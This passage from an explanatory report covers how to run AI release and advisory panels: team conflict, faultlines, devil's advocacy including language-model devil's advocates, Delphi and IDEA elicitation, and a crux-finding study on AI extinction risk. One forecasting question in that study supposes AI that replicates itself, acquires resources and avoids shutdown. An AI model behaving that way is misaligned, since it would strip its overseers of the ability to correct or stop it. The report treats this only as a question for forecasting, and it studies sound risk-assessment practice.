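An organiser can address two other kinds of conflict beforehand. Process conflict is disagreement about how to do the work and who does which part. Status conflict is a struggle over rank and influence within the group. Yuan and colleagues found that both were associated with worse performance (−.33 and −.38), more consistently than task conflict was, although they had only 15 samples for status conflict. On the release panel, members might quarrel about who should pay for a longer test, or whether a clinician's objection can delay a launch that the engineers have cleared. If the company decides before the first meeting who runs which test and how much weight each adviser's objection carries, the panel can focus on disagreements about the chatbot.

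### What keeps the two apart

De Dreu and Weingart collected several studies of what makes task conflict less harmful. Trust is one of the better supported conditions. Simons and Peterson (2000) found that task conflict was strongly linked to relationship conflict in teams with little trust, but only weakly linked in teams whose members trusted each other. This makes sense because almost any objection can be read charitably or uncharitably, and people are more likely to read it charitably when they trust the colleague who raised it.

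Another condition is psychological safety, which means that members expect no penalty for speaking up. Edmondson (1999) found that task conflict was more constructive in teams that had it. A panel whose members are always pleasant may have very little psychological safety if they are pleasant because nobody dares to object. The security engineer would need psychological safety to report a flaw in an age check he had built.

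Members also cope better with disagreement when they believe they succeed or fail together, and when they frame their objections as part of a shared problem. But De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict was still associated with slightly worse performance on average, even where it was only weakly linked to relationship conflict. They conclude that task conflict can have positive effects only when trust, openness and safety are all relatively high.

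Relationship conflict is hard to repair once it exists. De Dreu and Weingart cite research suggesting that teams do better to avoid it than to work through it, whether cooperatively or not. Yuan and colleagues are more willing to have managers discuss it openly. They found that relationship conflict did less damage when team members agreed on how much of it there was, so a manager might help by correcting mismatched impressions. But that result disappeared when they accounted for other differences between the studies, so the case for airing personal grievances in front of the whole panel is weak.

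Nearly all of this research concerns teams inside a single organisation. On an advisory panel, the penalty for speaking up may come from people outside the panel. An outside psychologist may fear losing a consulting contract or her colleagues' respect if she appears to approve a companion chatbot, and an employee may worry about what his manager will read in the minutes. A chair who welcomes objections can't do much about either fear. A guarantee that the company won't end a contract over an adviser's recommendation would probably help more, though researchers have not tested such guarantees on AI panels.

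Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict and relationship conflict both did less harm in samples from more individualistic countries. They suggest that people in those countries find open disagreement more acceptable. This adds a difficulty for international bodies, because members of a United Nations panel might have quite different ideas of how badly the same argument went.

### When every difference runs along the same line

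Some groups split more easily than others that are just as diverse. In 1998 Lau and Murnighan introduced the term "faultline" for a dividing line that appears when several differences between members coincide. A group with a strong faultline contains two subgroups whose members have a lot in common with each other and little with the other subgroup.

The release panel, for example, has two technical experts and two social experts. The company can also choose whether its advisers are employees or outsiders, and whether they are senior or junior. The table shows two ways of filling the seats, each with two employees and two outsiders, and with two senior and two junior members.

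| Adviser | Expertise | Panel with a faultline | Panel without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | Technical | Employee, senior | Employee, senior |
| Security engineer | Technical | Employee, senior | Outsider, junior |
| Psychologist | Social | Outsider, junior | Employee, junior |
| Lawyer | Social | Outsider, junior | Outsider, senior |

On the panel with a faultline, the evaluator shares all three characteristics with the engineer and none with the psychologist or the lawyer. On the other panel, any two members share exactly one characteristic. If the evaluator and the psychologist argue about dependence there, no member has an obvious side to join, because the two are both employees and the evaluator's fellow technical expert is an outsider like the lawyer.

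*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) combined 39 studies and found that groups with stronger faultlines had more task and relationship conflict, were less cohesive and performed worse. These effects were weaker in real organisations than in the laboratory. Sex and race contributed more to faultlines than education or professional background did, which is a reason not to assume that expertise alone will split a panel.

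Political differences may add to the problem. *"Can't Stand Ya!" The Effect of Team Political Diversity on Team Performance* (Telkamp, Pahng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that politically mixed teams perform worse because they have more relationship conflict. If the proposal is right, a panel would be at particular risk when its technical members lean one way on regulating technology companies and its social members lean the other, because any dispute about a test result would then resemble a political dispute they had already had elsewhere.

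The research covers students and ordinary work teams, so applying it to panels of technical and social experts is inference. AI panels seem unusually likely to have strong faultlines. Technical experts on frontier models often work for the companies that build them, because that is where the models are, while social experts more often come from universities, clinics or campaign groups. Expertise and employer line up almost perfectly in OpenAI's separate safety reviews and well-being council. The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" can add another difference that divides members the same way. Members of such a panel may easily mistake a disagreement about dependence for one between the company and its critics.

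A company or regulator can weaken the faultline by including members such as a security researcher from a university or a psychologist who works in the company's product team. A psychologist employed by the company is less independent than an outside one, so should join the outside specialists rather than replace them. Mixed pairs might also help. If the evaluator and the psychologist design the longer test together, they share responsibility for its result despite their different professions.

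Removing every difference would be a mistake because the panel still needs both kinds of expertise. The aim is to arrange the panel so that members can't predict what someone will say from where she works.

### Assigned dissent

Sometimes a panel has the opposite problem and everyone agrees from the start. The chair can then assign someone to disagree, in one of two well-known ways.

In devil's advocacy, one member argues against the group's preferred option, whatever she believes. If a release panel favoured full release, its lawyer might attack that plan's assumptions and evidence without having to propose an alternative. The group then revises or abandons the plan. Dialectical inquiry requires two full plans. One subgroup sets out a plan and the assumptions behind it, for example full release on the assumption that dependence is rare. Another subgroup builds an opposing plan from contrary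 assumptions, such as that dependence is common and slow to appear. They debate the two plans and try to agree on which assumptions to keep.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking in a laboratory study of strategic business decisions. Groups that used either method made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to go on working together. Losing some of that goodwill may be acceptable for a panel that meets once, but it is a bigger problem for a standing council, whose members have to keep working together.

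Schwenk (1990) reviewed the research on both methods and, according to De Dreu and Weingart's summary, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. De Dreu and Weingart also count an explicit devil's advocate among the conditions under which task conflict stays fairly constructive. One plausible reason is that people have less reason to resent someone for objecting when the chair told her to. Assigning the role doesn't always prevent personal friction, as *Uncovering hidden profiles* showed.

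### Dissenters who mean it

Other researchers view the devil's advocate much less favourably. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, compared three versions of the role with authentic dissent, in which the dissenter holds the view she defends. Participants who faced the authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced any version of the devil's advocate. In a related study from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could backfire by prompting people to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

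*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested both real disagreement and disagreement assigned to a devil's advocate in one experiment. The participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, working in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they did not. Some groups of each type used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at what further information the groups asked for, because groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing this bias.

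It may seem that Schwenk and Schweiger found that devil's advocates work while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt found that they don't. In fact they made different comparisons:

| Experiment | Assigned dissent compared with | Outcome | Which did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Groups seeking consensus | Quality of recommendations and assumptions | Assigned dissent |
| Nemeth, Brown and Rogers | An authentic dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Authentic dissent |
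| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Groups whose members really disagreed | Balance of the information sought | Authentic dissent |

The results are compatible, since assigned dissent can be better than none and still worse than genuine dissent. If a panel already includes someone who disagrees, the chair should make sure the panel hears her out, and gains little by assigning the role of dissenter to someone else. If the panel is unanimous, a devil's advocate is a reasonable second best.

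The outcomes also differ, which limits the comparison. Seeking balanced information and thinking of more solutions should both lead to better decisions, but neither directly measures decision quality. The strongest evidence that authentic dissent improves the final choice is still the pilot experiment, which did not include a devil's advocate. *Dissent as a facilitator*, a review of this research by Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), also concludes that researchers still have to work out how organisations can make the best use of dissent.

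Authenticity should matter for three reasons. First, sincere disagreement is itself a reason for the others to be less confident, whereas a devil's advocate gives them only her arguments, since she would have made the best case she could against any plan. Second, the group knows that a devil's advocate will probably vote with it in the end, so it can hear her out and carry on. That is harder to do with an authentic dissenter, especially when the decision must be unanimous. Third, an authentic dissenter may have formed her view from facts that nobody else has, as when the psychologist describes how dependence developed in the people she treated, while the lawyer can only argue that it might be common.

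A panel can abuse the devil's advocate role for the same reasons. A company that wants to launch can spend a lively half-hour on objections and record that it considered the opposing case. Even if everyone on the panel was chosen because they already favoured release, the record will look the same as one from a panel that took the objections seriously. Anyone who reads such a record should ask whether the person who objected would have voted against the launch.

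Authentic dissenters can still be badly informed or dislike the company for reasons unrelated to the product, and a panel that recruits people for their willingness to object may only get more relationship conflict. It makes more sense to recruit people who know different things, ask what each of them would choose, and seek views from outside the group if they all give the same answer.

### Language models as devil's advocates

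A language model can also play devil's advocate. It costs little, has no career to protect, and gives the other members no reason to hold a grudge against it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* with groups that received a recommendation from a separate AI system. They varied whether the devil's advocate responded to members or only posted objections, and whether it argued against the system's recommendation or the group's majority.

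One study found some evidence that groups relied on an AI system's recommendation more appropriately, following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, if a devil's advocate argued against the recommendation. Members didn't find the task much more work, and they rated the versions of the devil's advocate that responded to them more highly. This is promising for correcting excessive or insufficient trust in an AI system's advice, but it is weaker evidence about disagreement among experts.

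In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to an advisory panel. Each of 12 groups had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role, and made decisions both with and without a language model that supplied counterarguments. With the model, members found the atmosphere more flexible and were more satisfied with the discussion and the result, and the junior members benefited most. A junior member may find it easier to support an objection the model has already raised than to raise it alone. However, the experiment was small, and satisfaction is a doubtful measure of whether a devil's advocate helps, since Schweiger and colleagues found that the most satisfied groups made the worst recommendations.

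Both teams used models that are now well behind the best ones, so their results are weak evidence of how good a model's objections can be today. But better arguments would not remove the other difference between assigned and authentic dissent, which is that members know the model was told to object. The fact that it disagrees gives them no more reason to change their minds than a human devil's advocate's disagreement would. The model also has only the information they give it. It could infer from the briefing that age checks often fail and raise the question of whether this one does, but the engineer would still have to decide whether it was safe to answer.

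## Should experts give their judgements before they talk?

Experts who are estimating something should usually write down their own answers before they hear anyone else's, then discuss them, then revise them in private. Most forms of structured elicitation (collecting and combining expert judgements by a fixed procedure) follow roughly this order. The case for this order is fairly strong when the question has a factual answer and much weaker when the dispute is about values.

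Suppose the company asks the release panel how many of every 1,000 adult users will become dependent on the companion chatbot within three months. In private, the evaluator would say 5, the security engineer 10, the lawyer 30 and the psychologist 55, which averages 25. Suppose instead that they answer aloud, and everyone moves halfway towards the first number they hear. If the evaluator speaks first, the others say 7.5, 17.5 and 30, and the panel averages 15. If the psychologist speaks first, the others say 30, 32.5 and 42.5, and the panel averages 40, even though the advisers know the same things in both meetings.

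The size of that shift is invented, but people do move towards the group. *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by Sniezek in which groups of five students forecast a campus shop's sales. Some groups picked their best member to answer for them. After the discussion, these members changed their forecasts, always towards the group's average, and their error rose by 8.5%.

Rank probably makes people more likely to move toward an estimate they have heard, since a junior analyst who has just heard her director's number has an extra reason to adjust her own. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, advises organisers to remove names from estimates before showing them to the group. Nobody knows how much rank distorts estimates on an AI panel.

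Asking for answers early also has drawbacks. Faulmüller and colleagues found that people tend to stick with a first preference. Writing it down may make it harder to abandon. Private answers can also mislead the chair, as four secret ballots for full release would have done in the hidden profile. The organiser can reduce these problems by asking for estimates and the facts behind them rather than a preferred option, and by holding the discussion even when the estimates agree.

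### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented the Delphi method during the cold war. An organiser sends every expert the same question and background material, and each replies privately with an estimate and reasons. The organiser then sends back a summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who gave which. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. In the classic version the experts never meet, which prevents them from talking over each other but also means they can question each other only through the organiser.

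IDEA, a newer version of Delphi, puts a conversation in the middle. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and on the release panel the steps would go like this:

1. Investigate. Each adviser studies the evidence alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The psychologist might answer 15, 120, 55 and 80%.
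2. Discuss. The organiser shows everyone the estimates without names, and the panel talks about the differences. It may emerge that the psychologist counts anyone who would be distressed to lose the chatbot, while the evaluator counts only people who neglect work or family for it. Part of the gap between 5 and 55 is then about the meaning of a word.
3. Estimate. Each adviser answers again in private. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies the protocol to AI, experts need not agree at this point or even change their answers.
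4. Aggregate. The organiser combines the second set of answers mathematically, for example by averaging them.

A plain average gives every expert the same weight, whereas risk analyst Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the real questions, the experts answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. An expert gets one score for how closely her ranges meet that nine-in-ten target on the test questions, and another for how narrow they are. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and an expert who does badly enough gets no weight.

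If the test gave the evaluator 40% of the weight, the engineer 30%, the lawyer 20% and the psychologist 10%, the panel's estimate would fall from 25 to 16.5. If the weights were reversed, it would rise to 33.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who writes the test. Questions about how often age checks fail would favour the engineer, and questions about relapse rates would favour the psychologist. Neither set would necessarily identify the person who knows most about dependence on chatbots.

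### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

Suppose the company releases the chatbot to a limited number of adults and measures 20 dependent users per 1,000 after three months. The panel's average of 25 is off by 5. The closest panelists, the engineer and the lawyer, are each off by 10, so the average is more accurate than any individual estimate.

An exact identity explains this:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

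The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average. The identity holds because each adviser's error is the error of the group's average plus her distance from that average. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms disappear because the distances above and below the average add up to zero.

The table compares the release panel with an invented panel of four clinicians who have all treated people dependent on chatbots.

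| | Release panel | Four clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates per 1,000 users | 5, 10, 30, 55 | 30, 35, 40, 55 |
| Average | 25 | 40 |
| Average squared error | 412.5 | 487.5 |
| Variance | 387.5 | 87.5 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 400 |

The individual estimates are about equally bad on both panels. But the release panel's errors mostly cancel out, while the clinicians all guess too high because they have mainly met the users who came to harm. Averaging the clinicians' estimates therefore helps little, and the clinician who said 30 is closer to the truth than the group's average.

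The identity doesn't mean that more disagreement is always better. If the psychologist had said 75 instead of 55, the release panel's variance would have nearly doubled, to 762.5, but its average squared error would have risen by more, to 862.5, so the panel would have been off by 10 instead of 5.

The statistical case for mixing technical and social experts is that they may be wrong in different directions. The evaluator's short tests lead her to guess too low, and the psychologist's patients lead her to guess too high. On other AI questions, everyone may rely on the same few company reports and make the same mistake. Nobody can measure the errors until the true value is known, so a panel has to judge beforehand whether its members' sources of information really differ.

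### Tests of private estimates and discussion

In a 2001 review, also summarised in *Improving deliberation*, Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which a researcher averages the answers of people who never see each other's answers. Delphi did better in 12 of 14 studies, but that count doesn't show how large the improvement was.

In Sniezek's experiment it was small. All the students first forecast sales alone, and each group then used one of four procedures. The table shows how the group's forecast compared with the average of its members' private forecasts.

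| Procedure | Change in error |
| --- | --- |
| The group picks its best member to answer | −7.5% |
| Delphi | −2.3% |
| Members list reasons why the average may be too high or too low | −1.3% |
| Open discussion until everyone agrees | −0.8% |

The best members' own forecasts had 11.6% less error than the average, which supports the idea behind Cooke's method that a group should rely more on its most accurate people. But the forecasters were students predicting one shop's sales, and Sniezek warned that the results might not hold elsewhere.

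The most striking evidence for discussion comes from a much larger experiment, in which Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

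The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's private first answers. On questions nobody had discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced error by less than 3%, so having a second try does not explain the groups' lower error. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments, which they rated well above averaging their numbers or following whoever seemed most confident.

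A company with one panel should not expect a similar gain. Navajas and colleagues found that a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five private answers. The clear advantage appeared only when they averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups. When groups err in different directions, averaging their answers cancels some of the error, as it does for individuals. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

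This suggests that a company with 15 advisers might do better to hold three separate discussions of five, each with technical and social experts, than one discussion of 15. That is a modest extrapolation for factual estimates, but AI experts' errors may cancel less easily than those of people guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower, because the experts may have employers or professional reputations that depend on the answer.

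There is less evidence on IDEA specifically. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop the protocol, says it accurately predicted which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* says it did well in early comparisons with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Both endorsements are brief and come from people who use the method, so Navajas's experiment, which followed nearly the same sequence of steps, is probably the better guide.

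Researchers usually evaluate Cooke's method by using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the weighted answers, because the answers to the real questions are rarely known in time. Weighting has mostly beaten a plain average in these checks, though less reliably than on the questions used to set the weights. An AI panel would struggle to write a suitable test. It could score members' forecasts of next year's benchmark results, but that would give more weight to people who follow benchmarks, who may know little about harm to users.

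### Recent estimates of AI risk

In early 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reported a small pilot in enough detail to show how experts changed their minds. The pilot used IDEA to estimate how much a language model would help criminals create malicious software for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without a model at 25%. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the chance of success with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

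All nine participants in the pilot were specialists in cybersecurity and AI, from think tanks, universities, laboratories and government, so it cannot show how technical and social experts influence each other. Two left early and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question, leaving only five complete sets of answers.

The published data for the first three exercises include 19 pairs of estimates from before and after discussion. The estimate changed in 13 of the pairs, but the median change was only one percentage point. The largest change was a drop from 75% to 30%, in a group whose other published answers were about 25%. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may not have wanted to be the odd one out. The numbers would be the same either way, so it helps to ask people why they revised their estimates.

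Several of the same researchers later ran a more thorough study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each participant for up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in private rounds before and after an online discussion. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

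Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as people should if they treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently took little account of how far they were from their colleagues. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

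The same study also tested a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists in place of the experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the real ones did. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate. Still, five characters played by one model are likely to share its errors, which averaging can't remove. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the organiser as well as the panel. That makes an elicitation easy to repeat, but agreement among the simulated experts should count for much less than agreement among people with separate sources of information.

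The largest of these exercises covered AI risk as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished every round. The panel included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The study doesn't break the experts down by discipline, so we can't tell whether technical and social experts gave different answers.

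The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, though for most questions they rated only the kinds they knew about. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments. The paper reports their final ratings but not how much they had changed. Even if the ratings changed very little, it would be hard to know why, because the survey filled in each expert's previous answers and keeping them took no effort.

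On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the average, not how far apart the experts were. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophes were. A government would want to know about such differences, because four experts who all say 21.5% have the same average as one who says 80% and three who say 2%.

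### Questions that an average can't answer

Structured elicitation needs a question with a definite answer, such as "How many of every 1,000 users will score above a given level on a dependence questionnaire after three months?" rather than "Is the chatbot safe?" Making the question precise is useful in itself, but it can leave out what people care about. For example, Saeri and colleagues' category of overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth when experts chose the three that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may not fully capture some of the experts' concerns, or that people worry more about risks outside their own field.

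Values cannot sensibly be averaged. If two advisers want full release because adults should be free to choose, and two want to hold the chatbot back because lonely people need protection, the halfway point is restricted release, which none of them supports. Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked who should be responsible for addressing each risk. They conclude that better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about norms, such as where liability should fall along the chain of companies behind an AI system. More rounds of estimates could clarify those norms but would not show whose are right.

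A version called the Policy Delphi avoids some of this by using the rounds to draw out opposing positions rather than to reach agreement. This suits disputes about values better, though it leaves the decision-maker to choose between the positions.

Mixed panels can use these methods. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* used IDEA with 33 participants to look for emerging issues in AI, national security and human enhancement. Its organisers sought a balance of fields, including philosophy, computer science, political science and neuroscience, and kept all scores anonymous. But participants from different fields may have different reasons for their scores, and readers can't see those reasons if a report gives only the average.

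This happened on a small scale in the pilot on malicious software, whose organisers had split the experts into two groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. On the fourth exercise, a member of this group moved from 40% to 55%, towards colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. The other group gave lower estimates because they thought the exercises were tidy puzzles that bore little resemblance to a real attack. The overall average fell between the two groups and matched neither line of reasoning. The useful finding was that the groups disagreed about how well the exercises predict success in a real attack, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests that measure the real task more directly.

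An organiser can spot such splits by plotting every estimate and keeping the reasons next to the numbers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management, notes that the discussion may reveal rival causal explanations that need further investigation. For disagreements that remain after a Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would distinguish between their views.

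## How can opposed experts find out why they disagree?

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists jointly design a decisive test of their rival claims, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Experts on AI often can't run such a test because they disagree about events that are years away. They can still look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute, and say in advance how they would react to each answer. Looking for cruxes is meant to explain why experts' estimates differ, whereas Delphi and IDEA are meant to produce a better estimate.

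### From a quarrel to a list of questions

Suppose the company asks the release panel for the probability that harm to users will force it to withdraw the companion chatbot within a year. The evaluator says 3% and the psychologist says 40%.

Each expert first restates the other's view until the other accepts the summary. For example, an evaluator might say that a psychologist expects ordinary users to become dependent. The psychologist might reply that her worry is a small group of users who were already isolated. The correction matters because a trial that reported only the average user's score could miss that group.

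Next they break the dispute into parts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, which the two advisers can use as a checklist. The definitional question is what counts as dependence, and the factual question is how many users develop it. The causal question is whether the chatbot makes people lonelier or merely attracts lonely people, and the moral question is whether adults should be free to take the risk. The advisers can agree on a definition and forecast the answers to the factual and causal questions, but they can't forecast an answer to the moral one.

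They then write questions with a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer, and each forecasts the answers privately. One question might be whether more than 2% of users will score above the dependence threshold on the psychologist's questionnaire three months into a restricted release. The evaluator gives this a 15% chance and the psychologist 60%.

Finally, each expert writes down what she would believe if the answer were yes and if it were no. An unwelcome result is much easier to explain away if nobody recorded beforehand what it would mean. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), academics who had been through such collaborations gave similar advice. One described the agreements made before a project as "almost" a contract.

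### What a crux is worth

If the evaluator would stay at 3% whatever the questionnaire showed, the question is worth nothing to her. Suppose instead that a "yes" would raise her estimate to 10%. A "no" must then lower it, because her present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

3% = 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × (estimate after "no")

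Her estimate after a "no" is therefore about 1.8%. She has a 15% chance of moving up by 7 points and an 85% chance of moving down by about 1.2, so she expects to move by about 2.1 points. By the same equation, someone who says that either answer would make them more worried is being inconsistent, because they should already be more worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures this differently. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a logarithmic scale, because many of its forecasters gave very low probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but counts for only a tenth of a point, while a move from 15% to 18% counts for three points. The following formula reproduces the report's worked examples:

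value = H(p) − [c × H(p after "yes") + (1 − c) × H(p after "no")]

where H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the person's present estimate, c is the chance she gives to a "yes", and H measures her uncertainty, which is zero when she is sure and greatest at 50%. The value of a question is how much uncertainty she expects it to remove. For the evaluator, the questionnaire is worth about 0.0046. Learning for certain whether the company will withdraw the chatbot would be worth 0.0585, so the questionnaire is worth about 8% as much. That percentage is easier to compare between people than the raw number.

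A crux can also bring two people closer together or drive them apart. Suppose the psychologist would go from 40% to 55% after a "yes" and to 17.5% after a "no". The gap between her and the evaluator, now 37 points, would grow to 45 points after a "yes" and shrink to about 16 after a "no". To weight the two outcomes, the institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds for a "yes", which here works out at a 34% chance. The expected gap is then about 26 points. (The institute uses a logarithmic scale here as well, but percentage points are easier to follow.)

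When the institute looked for cruxes in a real dispute over whether AI will wipe out humanity, it found much weaker ones than in this invented example.

### Eight weeks on the risk of extinction

The study followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave much higher chances of extinction from AI than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never fully considered the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute therefore gave a smaller group more time and help in April and May 2023.

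The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, and then searched more widely.

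Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions.

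| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to the small shift in the concerned group. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Yet concerned participants had often predicted that new AI policies would barely change their estimates. People may not know well what would change their minds, which is a problem for a method that relies on asking them.

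Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the groups disagreed mainly because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side had. The sceptics had also done assigned reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts on it. If they had only needed to hear the case, they should have changed their views more than they did. But the organisers never directly asked participants during the project whether they felt understood, and some said afterwards that the other group had misunderstood them. The study shows that people can summarise an opponent's arguments well and still disagree, but it didn't fully test whether opponents would accept those summaries.

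### The cruxes they found

The table shows five of the questions, all with a deadline around 2030. The last two columns give the median estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is "yes" and if it is "no". Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average out exactly.

| Question | Group | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
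| Will METR or a similar body find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| | Sceptical | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptical | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
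| | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| | Sceptical | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Will the American economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptical | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The question about METR did most to bring the groups together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question came first for only seven. Even so, its expected effect was small. In the middle-ranked pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen that gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Since both thought a "no" more likely, the institute calculated that the question would on average close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage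 point.

A crux can bring opponents closer even when mainly one side moves. Here most of the expected agreement came from a "no", after which the concerned group would worry a little less and the sceptics would hardly change their view. A "yes" would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but the median sceptic gave it only a 1% chance. Concerned participants disagreed about whether a "yes" would show that dangerous AI was closer or that testers were catching it in time.

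Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most valuable one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply follow their peers. But the groups trusted different people. If the alignment researchers did not halve their estimates, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not change their views, so the question was expected to widen the gap. Before commissioning an expert's report to settle a dispute, an organiser should check that both sides respect the expert.

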